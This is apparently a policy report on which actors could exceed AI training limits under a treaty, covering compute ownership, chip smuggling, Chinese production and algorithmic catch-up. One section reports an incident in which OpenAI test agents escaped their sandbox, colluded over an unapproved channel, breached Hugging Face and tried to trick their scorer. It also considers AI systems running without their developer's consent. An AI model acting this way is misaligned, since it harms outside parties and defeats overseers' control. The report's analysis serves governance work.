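| Follower or open-weight developer | Trains models that trail the leaders, as Woodward and Rogoyski report of Kimi K3 | Inferred: little before publication, hardly needed afterwards | Inferred: gains users and standing by publishing |
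| Compute owner or cloud provider | Inferred: has the chips but often lacks the researchers and the weights | Inferred: little, since a large site cannot move | Inferred: earns rent and may not know what customers run |
| Small group or wealthy individual | Slow progress without a new approach, according to Scher; inferred: can adapt open models and run smaller ones | Inferred: almost none after discovery | Possibly ideology, according to Scher |
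| Insider or thief | Inferred: can copy a model but needs someone's chips to run it | Inferred: none, unless a state offers shelter | Inferred: money, conviction or orders from a state |

Six of the seven judgements on political capacity are inferred, far more than in either of the other columns. Research on AI agreements has concentrated on chips and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, analyse only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles or questions of sovereignty. Horton and colleagues asked which states could keep cooling the planet despite determined opposition. The works on AI cited here include no comparable study of who could finish a training run despite sanctions or attack.

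The two fields differ most over private actors. The imagined billionaire Greenfinger had no aircraft to buy, whereas private AI companies already own the equivalent of a fleet and train frontier models as their ordinary business. Like the aerospace companies, they are subject to a government that can stop them, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its models showed.

In the last row, capacity depends heavily on who is behind the theft. Scher doubts that AI companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state, and Belfield also considers companies less secure than states. An employee who steals a model's weights gains very little because they have no data centre to run them in, but a foreign intelligence service has one and may gain a frontier model.

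### Companies with a state behind them

Real actors often combine two rows. The most important combination is a company that exceeds a limit while its government quietly allows it. The company supplies the engineers and the cluster, and the government supplies the political capacity the company lacks. The government could do this without giving an order, by letting an investigation drag on, ensuring the data centre gets enough electricity, or refusing to act on complaints from abroad.

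Governments and AI companies have grown close in several ways. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes Chinese AI companies as tightly integrated with the Chinese armed forces. In the United States, by contrast, it says that defence agencies could make little use of the most powerful models. The paper mentions China to support its call for closer partnerships in the United States and does not examine any particular company, so it is weak evidence of what a given Chinese developer would do with a forbidden model.

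In the West, Stix and colleagues say that frontier companies may merge with future government projects or come under partial state control. They also suggest a trade in which a company tells its government about its internal systems and receives energy and better security in return. The government would then learn early of any breach, but it would also have an interest in the company's success. Belfield considers a partnership of companies and allied states under American leadership, and warns that states outside it might respond by racing. Such a partnership would be a hybrid that includes several governments, and a rival would find it hard to tell which of them had broken the agreement.

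Tacit support is hard to prove because a government can always claim that its company deceived it. The best evidence may be how the government responds when other states present what they know. A government that meets its duty under the model treaty and halts the run within days was probably deceived, but one that spends weeks asking for more proof while the run continues is acting as a sponsor, whatever it knew at the start.

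Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weights models to dependent middle powers as a hedge, because nobody can withdraw a model that a state already holds. A government that follows this advice has a reason to welcome the release of a strong open model, even one that breaks a limit the government has agreed to.

### A secret state project

A superpower that accepted a cap on training and then secretly built a data centre to exceed it would rank at the top in technical capacity. It could assign engineers, buy chips through front companies and pay more than any business would. Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that states are limited to the methods companies use, since companies often choose a method only because it saves money.

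*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme example of how far a rich state could go. A state could in principle put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and train there. But the cost and delay would be so great that this would make sense only for an operator who valued concealment above all else, and a state would probably find easier ways to cheat.

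The size of the hidden site depends on what the state wants. At the rate assumed for the sixteen chips above, 100,000 chips would pass the model treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and a thousand would pass it in about twelve days. A state that only wanted to exceed the cap would need only a fairly small building. It would need the huge site to build a more capable model than anyone else's, which is the more plausible reason for taking the risk.

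While the project stays hidden, the state can rely on secrecy instead of political capacity, because nobody imposes sanctions over a data centre they have not found. After discovery, it needs as much political capacity as possible. A superpower might finish the training run under threat, but a smaller state would probably have to stop unless the run was nearly complete.

A secret project's staff could expose it, because the pool of experts is small and former colleagues may notice who has gone quiet. Scher expects this weakness to fade because, although most AI research now takes both experts and compute, a secret project will need only compute once AI systems do the research well enough.

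### A mid-sized open-weight developer

Moonshot AI illustrates the second case, although it has broken no agreed limit. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, which the best closed models achieved for about twenty of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers of those models would find a smaller gap. Kimi K3 could still sometimes carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended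 network, and its own safeguards did not block the attempts.

A company like this could not easily hide. It has offices and investors, is subject to a government, and depends on a large cluster with an owner. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller clusters, which would make inspection harder. That might conceal the run, but the company would still be well known in the field. Scher counts DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, among the generally law-abiding organisations, and a company that wants customers and investors has good reason to remain law-abiding.

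A company that plans to release a model's weights openly has little political capacity before publication. Its government could stop the release with a letter, and a cloud provider could cut off its access to chips. Once the weights are on thousands of computers, fining or closing the company would no longer remove the model from use. Any limit on open release therefore has to take effect before publication, when the authorities may not yet know what the model can do.

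Publishing a model also changes the capacity of other actors. A middle power that could not train such a model can now adapt it, and a small group that could not train one either can run it on a few dozen rented chips. Geoengineering has no equivalent, because a state that builds a fleet of aircraft does not make that fleet available to others. For AI, the technical column of the table needs updating after every major open release.

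### A small ideological research group

Suppose a dozen researchers believe limits on AI are wrong and keep working after their country bans frontier research. Their greatest advantage is that ideas can take little compute to test. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's investigation of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of these methods took less than the capacity of eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number of chips the model treaty would let anyone hold undeclared, and Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

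Much of what such a group finds may be useless. People who train large models report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at large scale. To test its methods at that scale, the group would have to rent a larger cluster. If inspectors reviewed the training code on large clusters, as Scher proposes, they would see an unknown method and discover the group.

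A ban would also deprive it of money and colleagues. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level if governments criminalised the work, though he calls the figure speculative. A rich backer could replace the lost funding but would still have to find a supplier willing to break the law.

The group is therefore unlikely to train a frontier model by itself and is more dangerous as a source of methods. Ideological researchers may want to publish their findings, which a state or company with a large cluster could then use. One good algorithm can make every large cluster that uses it more productive, so the grassroots balloon movement, in which each balloon adds only the few kilograms it carries, is a poor comparison. Scher notes that publishing would also make the researchers easy for the police to find.

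If the group obtained a model that could do research as well as a good engineer, it would no longer need the experts it could not recruit. It would still need chips, but how many is uncertain because researchers disagree about how much compute limits research once AI systems do the work.

### AI agents acting without permission

All seven types in the table consist of people. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and the agents got out of the isolated computers on which the tests were running. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were behind it. According to OpenAI's *The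 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents accessed servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards.

Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages through an unapproved channel between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators studied about 1,300 records of agents' work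 that OpenAI supplied, but did not examine the company's safeguards or confirm its own report.

Several writers had proposed a separate class before the incident. Hendrycks and colleagues list uncontrolled AI systems beside states and terrorists. Generous and colleagues call a powerful rogue AI a possible "novel class of threat actor", because defence planning deals with human opponents and such a system might be impossible to deter or threaten. The incident gives their argument some support, since OpenAI describes dangerous actions that no human had directed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to help the others, and some refused to take part. A foreign government that treated the attack as OpenAI's policy would have misread it, and threatening the agents with sanctions would have been pointless.

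Woodward and Rogoyski object to talk of models "going rogue". They think this draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly, when the models did what OpenAI had told them to do. Much of OpenAI's own account supports their view of who was responsible. The company found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Its usual monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed several earlier signs. Hugging Face's chief executive said that he saw no malicious intent, referring to OpenAI rather than its agents.

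The claim that the models simply followed instructions is weaker. Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating, but records published a month later show agents trying to make cheating look legitimate. Some noted that the attack was probably outside their task and then went ahead, while others in the same tests declined. The instructions and poor isolation explain how the attack became possible, but not fully why some agents joined and others refused.

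Even so, the July agents do not need their own row. They trained no new model, and the models ran on OpenAI's equipment. On 19 July the company's monitoring raised an alarm, and OpenAI began to stop the tests. The incident fits the row for leading developers, as a case of a developer exceeding limits without deciding to. Treating the agents as a separate actor would also give developers an excuse. A treaty can avoid this by holding developers answerable for whatever their systems do, as the model treaty holds each state answerable for the companies in its jurisdiction.

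That solution depends on a developer who can still switch the system off. An AI system would become an actor if it could obtain a copy of its weights and enough chips to run on, and keep running without its developer's consent. Its technical capacity would depend on how much compute it could rent or steal. It would have no territory or allies, so it would rely on staying hidden, like the secret state project. Its decision context would be the goals its training had produced, which its developer might not know.

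## Who has enough computing power

An actor that wants to train a model beyond an agreed limit needs chips before anything else. How many it needs depends on the size of the run and on how long it can wait:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves in practice. It stays well below 100 per cent, partly because chips have to wait for data from one another, and the figures below assume 40 per cent. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at top speed, so 100,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 4 × 10¹⁹. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty-five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, would take them roughly 145 days. The same run would take about 40 years on 1,000 chips, but far more actors could carry out smaller runs.

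| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the model treaty's cap) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate for GPT-4) | 1.6 years | 58 days | 6 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |

The times in the table are longer than those given earlier for clusters of sixteen, a thousand and 100,000 chips because the earlier ones assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic. An actor who could use 8-bit arithmetic throughout training would need about 40 per cent of the time shown.

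To finish within a hundred days, the actor would need about 145,000 H100s for the largest run, 5,800 for one the size of GPT-4's and 290 to reach the treaty's cap. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips would cost about $4.5 billion, $180 million and $9 million respectively. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, estimates in *AI Chip Owners* that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. The three clusters would then need about 200 megawatts, 8 megawatts and 0.4 megawatts. Only a few companies and governments can assemble the largest cluster, but a university could assemble the smallest.

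An actor with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. With 10,000 H100s, the largest run would take four years. According to Epoch AI, the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would grow more than a hundredfold before the run ended. The actor would have broken the limit, but its model would be far behind the frontier.

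### Owners and users of AI chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone held a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of about five million H100s, mostly in chips of its own design. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the top American owners. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

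Other owners, including smaller cloud companies, held the remaining quarter or so. Epoch cannot break this part down fully, so its data do not show how much compute a middle power such as France or India controls. Epoch also counts compute by the owner's nationality, so an American company's data centre in Europe counts as American.

The companies that train frontier models often rent their chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

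| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
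| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

Any of the five could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a month if it stopped everything else, but none would normally do so. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and the other half for research and training. Epoch found that in 2024 most of the research and training half went to experiments and only a minority to final training runs.

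For the same reason, these totals do not show how much compute went into the leading models of 2026, and reliable public figures are lacking. If OpenAI had used a tenth of its end-2025 capacity for one hundred-day training run, the run would have reached about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP; with half, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷. The company planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Negotiators who wanted a cap just below the frontier would have to ask developers how much compute their leading models had used.

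The largest data centres are easier to measure, because satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first for November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real order of the top three could differ. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should overtake all three in 2028, with a planned 2,263 megawatts.

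Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is much smaller. It has 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and should have 141,000 by early 2028. On paper, its current capacity is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months, if Huawei's chips reached 40 per cent utilisation.

### Renting chips and seizing them

A developer can reach the frontier without owning its hardware, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But a developer that rents chips keeps its capacity only as long as the cloud provider and the provider's government allow it. To break an agreed limit using those chips, it would need a provider that did not know or did not object.

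Chinese developers rent computing power abroad, mostly legally. American export controls cover the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to them, as Anthropic points out in *2028* (2026). The paper argues for tighter controls on the company's Chinese competitors, but its main evidence here comes from the Financial Times, which reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. In June 2025 Malaysia's government was checking a similar report that Chinese engineers had flown in with training data and planned to take the finished models home (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to remote access. The Senate had not passed the bill by May.

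Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) suggests that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute. The figure depends on the share assumed, but it implies that rental may be at least as important to China as smuggling. If the United States and China agreed on a cap, rented compute would also be the part of China's supply that Washington could cut off fastest.

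A government can also requisition chips on its own territory. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, and a president might try to apply it to a cloud provider. For a superpower, requisition would mostly turn private capacity into state capacity. It could make a bigger difference to a state with no frontier developer. Nvidia counted hardware equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in a week and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five and a half months. A host government that seized such a data centre would still have to find engineers who could use it, and would be unlikely to get spare parts from Nvidia. The seizure would also frighten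 off other foreign investors in its data centres.

### The scale of smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

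Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the chips that, according to prosecutors and journalists, had left lawful supply chains for China or gone missing. These came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure for doubtful claims and then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely turnover, which gave 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch assumes about a quarter, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

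Courts have not yet tested many of the allegations. In the largest case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, but explicitly alleged only that $510 million worth had reached China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This supports Epoch's figure less than it seems to, because both draw on the same 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

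Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says in *Geopolitics of AI* that this gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, believes its findings almost certainly understate the smuggling because they cover only six months of government records. Smuggled technology also reaches Russia, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

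Smuggled chips are spread among many buyers. Dealers told reporters of customers who ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and of one order for 2,000. If those 2,000 were H100s, their buyer could reach the model treaty's cap in about two weeks and match GPT-4's training compute in under ten months, but would need twenty years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Smuggling on this scale would defeat a low limit, but threatening a high one would require combining many buyers' chips. The Chinese state is the obvious candidate to do that.

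### Chinese production and the chokepoints

China would not need smuggled chips if it made enough of its own. Domestic chips made up 41 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025, according to figures that Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave to a US congressional committee. Huawei accounted for about half of the sales of domestic chips. Before 2023, Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more of the market.

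That is a large share of a small supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent within Epoch's ranges. Much of it also depends on foreign parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a very fast type that sits beside the processor, and Chinese firms have been using up a stockpile built before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese-made memory, Epoch expects its output to reach about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

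SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, calculated that Chinese plants could produce tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. This is compatible with Epoch's forecast, because the processors would also need suitable memory to work as AI chips. Chan, however, sees the manufacture of advanced processors as the main short-term bottleneck. If the bottleneck is memory, as Epoch argues, foreign memory would raise output quickly, but even ten times China's expected domestic memory supply would bring Huawei to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's production in 2028.

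Comparing Huawei with Nvidia shows who is likely to lead, but breaking a limit takes much less computing power than leading. Huawei should make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, about six times what a hundred-day training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires. It is less clear whether its chips can handle such a run. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from Tech Buzz China, examines this claim and several others. If Meituan's claim is true, China may already be able to break most conceivable limits without American hardware.

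A change in American export policy could alter China's computing capacity faster than Chinese chip production could. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chan thinks American export controls have slowed Chinese developers but may speed up the country's chip industry in the long run. Anthropic sees little evidence of the second effect, and Epoch's forecasts support Anthropic's view until the end of the decade.

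The controls work at all because a few companies perform steps that nobody else can. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's processors and joins them to their memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, lacks ASML's best machines and fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Epoch does not expect China to have usable ones until after 2030.

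These chokepoints give some governments a power that the classification of actors does not capture. The Netherlands cannot train a frontier model, but it can keep others from making the necessary chips by refusing to sell them chipmaking machines. This would limit only future production and would not affect the equivalent of about twenty million H100s that owners already had at the end of 2025.

### Chips that train and chips that run models

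Adding up H100-equivalents leaves out how well chips exchange data, which matters much more for training a model than for running it. In training, thousands of chips work on the same weights and must repeatedly combine their results, so one slow connection can delay all of them. A finished model such as Kimi K3 can run on a small group of chips that exchanges little data with chips outside it. In Nvidia's current systems, a chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to others in its rack but only 100 to chips in other racks, so engineers arrange training runs to keep the heaviest traffic within each rack.

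In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by arranging chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could generate text for customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run, so a company under a training ban could keep its business.

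Half the chips Huawei plans to make in 2026 have slower memory and are specialised for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt. A count of all Chinese chips therefore overstates what China could train. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand to estimate a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents within a total of at least 558,000. The total could be 2.8 million if only a fifth of the fleet is in use at any time. The training cluster alone could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four months, provided its chips are connected well enough to work as one.

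The difference between hardware for training and hardware for running models limits only who can train, because a training cluster can also run models. A developer that finished a forbidden training run could deploy thousands of copies of the model on the same chips, without new hardware. Post-training also weakens the distinction, because when a model learns from its own attempts at a task, the developer's chips spend much of their time running the model to produce those attempts. This work can use slower connections than pre-training needs.

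### Training across many sites

If separate data centres could train one model together, an actor would no longer need a single giant site. Scher and Thiergart think several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run this way. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, enough for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days if the distance between them did not slow training.

Spreading a training run across distant sites slows it down, because data travel more slowly between sites than within one, and chips sit idle for longer. If utilisation fell from 40 to 20 per cent, the run would take 290 days; at 10 per cent it would take nineteen months. An actor with enough chips could make up for the lost speed by adding sites.

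The size of the loss at this scale is uncertain. The most ambitious claim comes from China, where a research network that opened in December 2025 links forty cities and supposedly achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. If that is correct, distance would barely reduce efficiency. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, relays the figure, which needs independent confirmation before anyone bases a treaty on it.

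Pooling sites, even with perfect efficiency, would not increase the total number of chips. An actor with only 1,000 H100s would gain nothing, and an actor with 5,000 at one site could already complete a run the size of GPT-4's in under four months without partners. Pooling matters mainly when the limit is high and an actor has many chips spread across sites. China is such an actor, and a coalition of middle powers could be another. Ten states with 5,000 H100s each could together finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months, if they agreed on who would control the model.

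The possibility also affects which sites governments can exempt from inspection. Exempting every site with fewer than 10,000 chips would be safe only if small sites could not work together. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, which are far more numerous than the giant ones.

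## How much cheaper it is to follow than to lead

The number of chips an actor needs also depends on when it starts and whose work it can use. A developer that reaches a capability years after the leader needs much less compute, and an actor that copies a finished model needs even less. A violator may also need fewer resources to break a limit than everyone else needs to enforce it.

### The falling cost of a known capability

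Better algorithms and better training data reduce the compute that a developer needs for a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by the same factor each year, then

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the compute that the first developer used, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. A hundredfold fall takes log 100 / log g years.

The main estimates of g run from 3 to 60. The lowest comes from Anson Ho and others (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews such estimates, gives 6 as the result of that paper's main method and offers its own guess of 10. The highest values come from *Catch-Up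 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted the model treaty.

| Basis of the estimate | g | Years until the requirement falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3 | 4.2 |
| 179 models on one scale | 6 | 2.6 |
| Epoch author's guess for all training, including post-training | 10 | 2.0 |
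| Models of 2023–2025, median across capability levels | 16 | 1.7 |
| The same models, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 |

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 145,000 H100s for a hundred days. If the compute requirement fell a hundredfold, 1,450 H100s would be enough, and they would cost about $45 million instead of $4.5 billion. The requirement would have to fall 500-fold to fit under the model treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 5.7 years if it falls by a factor of 3 each year and a year and a half if it falls by a factor of 60.

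Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, so the dollar cost falls almost fourfold a year even if g is only 3. Two older cases fit that pace. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

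### Why the estimates disagree

Studies of algorithmic progress measure different things. The 2024 study leaves out post-training. MIRI measures what it calls catch-up, which is how quickly others reach a model's level with less compute, by any means, including post-training and learning from a stronger model's output. A follower also knows that the goal is attainable, and may know roughly how the leader got there. Catch-up is therefore the better measure for an actor outside a limit, and 3 is probably too low an estimate of it.

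However, the high figures rest on little data. For each of several capability levels, MIRI found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and drew a line through them. Most lines rest on two to eight models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly fall in required compute ranges from twofold at one level to 30,000-fold at another. Leaving out the level with the 30,000-fold fall would lower the weighted average from 60 to about 25. A reader who criticised the method still forecast that the compute needed for the level a DeepSeek model had just reached would fall thirteenfold over the following year, from 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

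Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that, in image recognition, the estimated contribution of better algorithms also depends on the performance level chosen. Early models could reach an easy level with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. At a hard level, the old methods might have needed almost unlimited compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. Newer models may also score higher partly because their training was aimed at the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

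Several lower estimates are close to one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that put the factor at 3 or 4 a year, one of them calculated from the falling prices of open models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. The Epoch author's estimate of 10 is a reasonable working figure for catch-up, but his 80 per cent range runs from 2 to 50. At a factor of 2, a hundredfold fall would take more than six years.

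### Why leaders stay ahead

Cheaper training does not by itself let followers catch up with the leaders. Pilz and colleagues, building on *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor can get a better model for the same money. In their example, a large investor reaches a new capability first, then a medium-sized company does, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the large investor has something better.

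The leaders' budgets also grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If g is 3, more compute and better methods together give the leaders as much each year as a fifteenfold increase in compute would have given them with the old methods. A follower with a fixed budget would improve only threefold a year and would need about two and a half years to match each year of the leaders' progress. Leading companies are also more secretive about their methods than they used to be. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

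Pilz and colleagues describe a case in which the followers do catch up. If better performance stops being useful or possible, the leaders reach a ceiling while everyone else's costs keep falling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that small developers catch up in the long run even without such a ceiling, provided some progress is shared. Its model makes the simplifying assumption that every advance is available to all developers, but secret advances could slow the small ones substantially.

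How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is the best recent check on these arguments. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capability, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. In hacking, the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own hacking index.

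The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers run open models on outside hosting services.

So far, the record supports Pilz and colleagues, since access has widened and the leaders are still ahead. But the record covers well-funded second-tier developers, so it doesn't show what an actor with a small, fixed budget could do. A steady lag of a few months suggests that these developers have also been raising their budgets or learning from the leaders' models.

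How much the lag matters depends on the actor's purpose. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. This is a serious handicap for a company competing for customers or a state seeking military superiority. But an actor that only wants help with one kind of cyberattack can wait until the capability it needs becomes cheap.

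### Copying, distilling and stealing

An actor who starts from published weights skips the training run, data collection, failed experiments and most of the research staff, and pays only to run the model and for any further training. The chips to run one copy of Kimi K3 cost around $1.1 million, compared with $180 million for a hundred-day training run the size of GPT-4's. An actor with a copy can also remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models are much cheaper to run than closed ones, and that AISI warns defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

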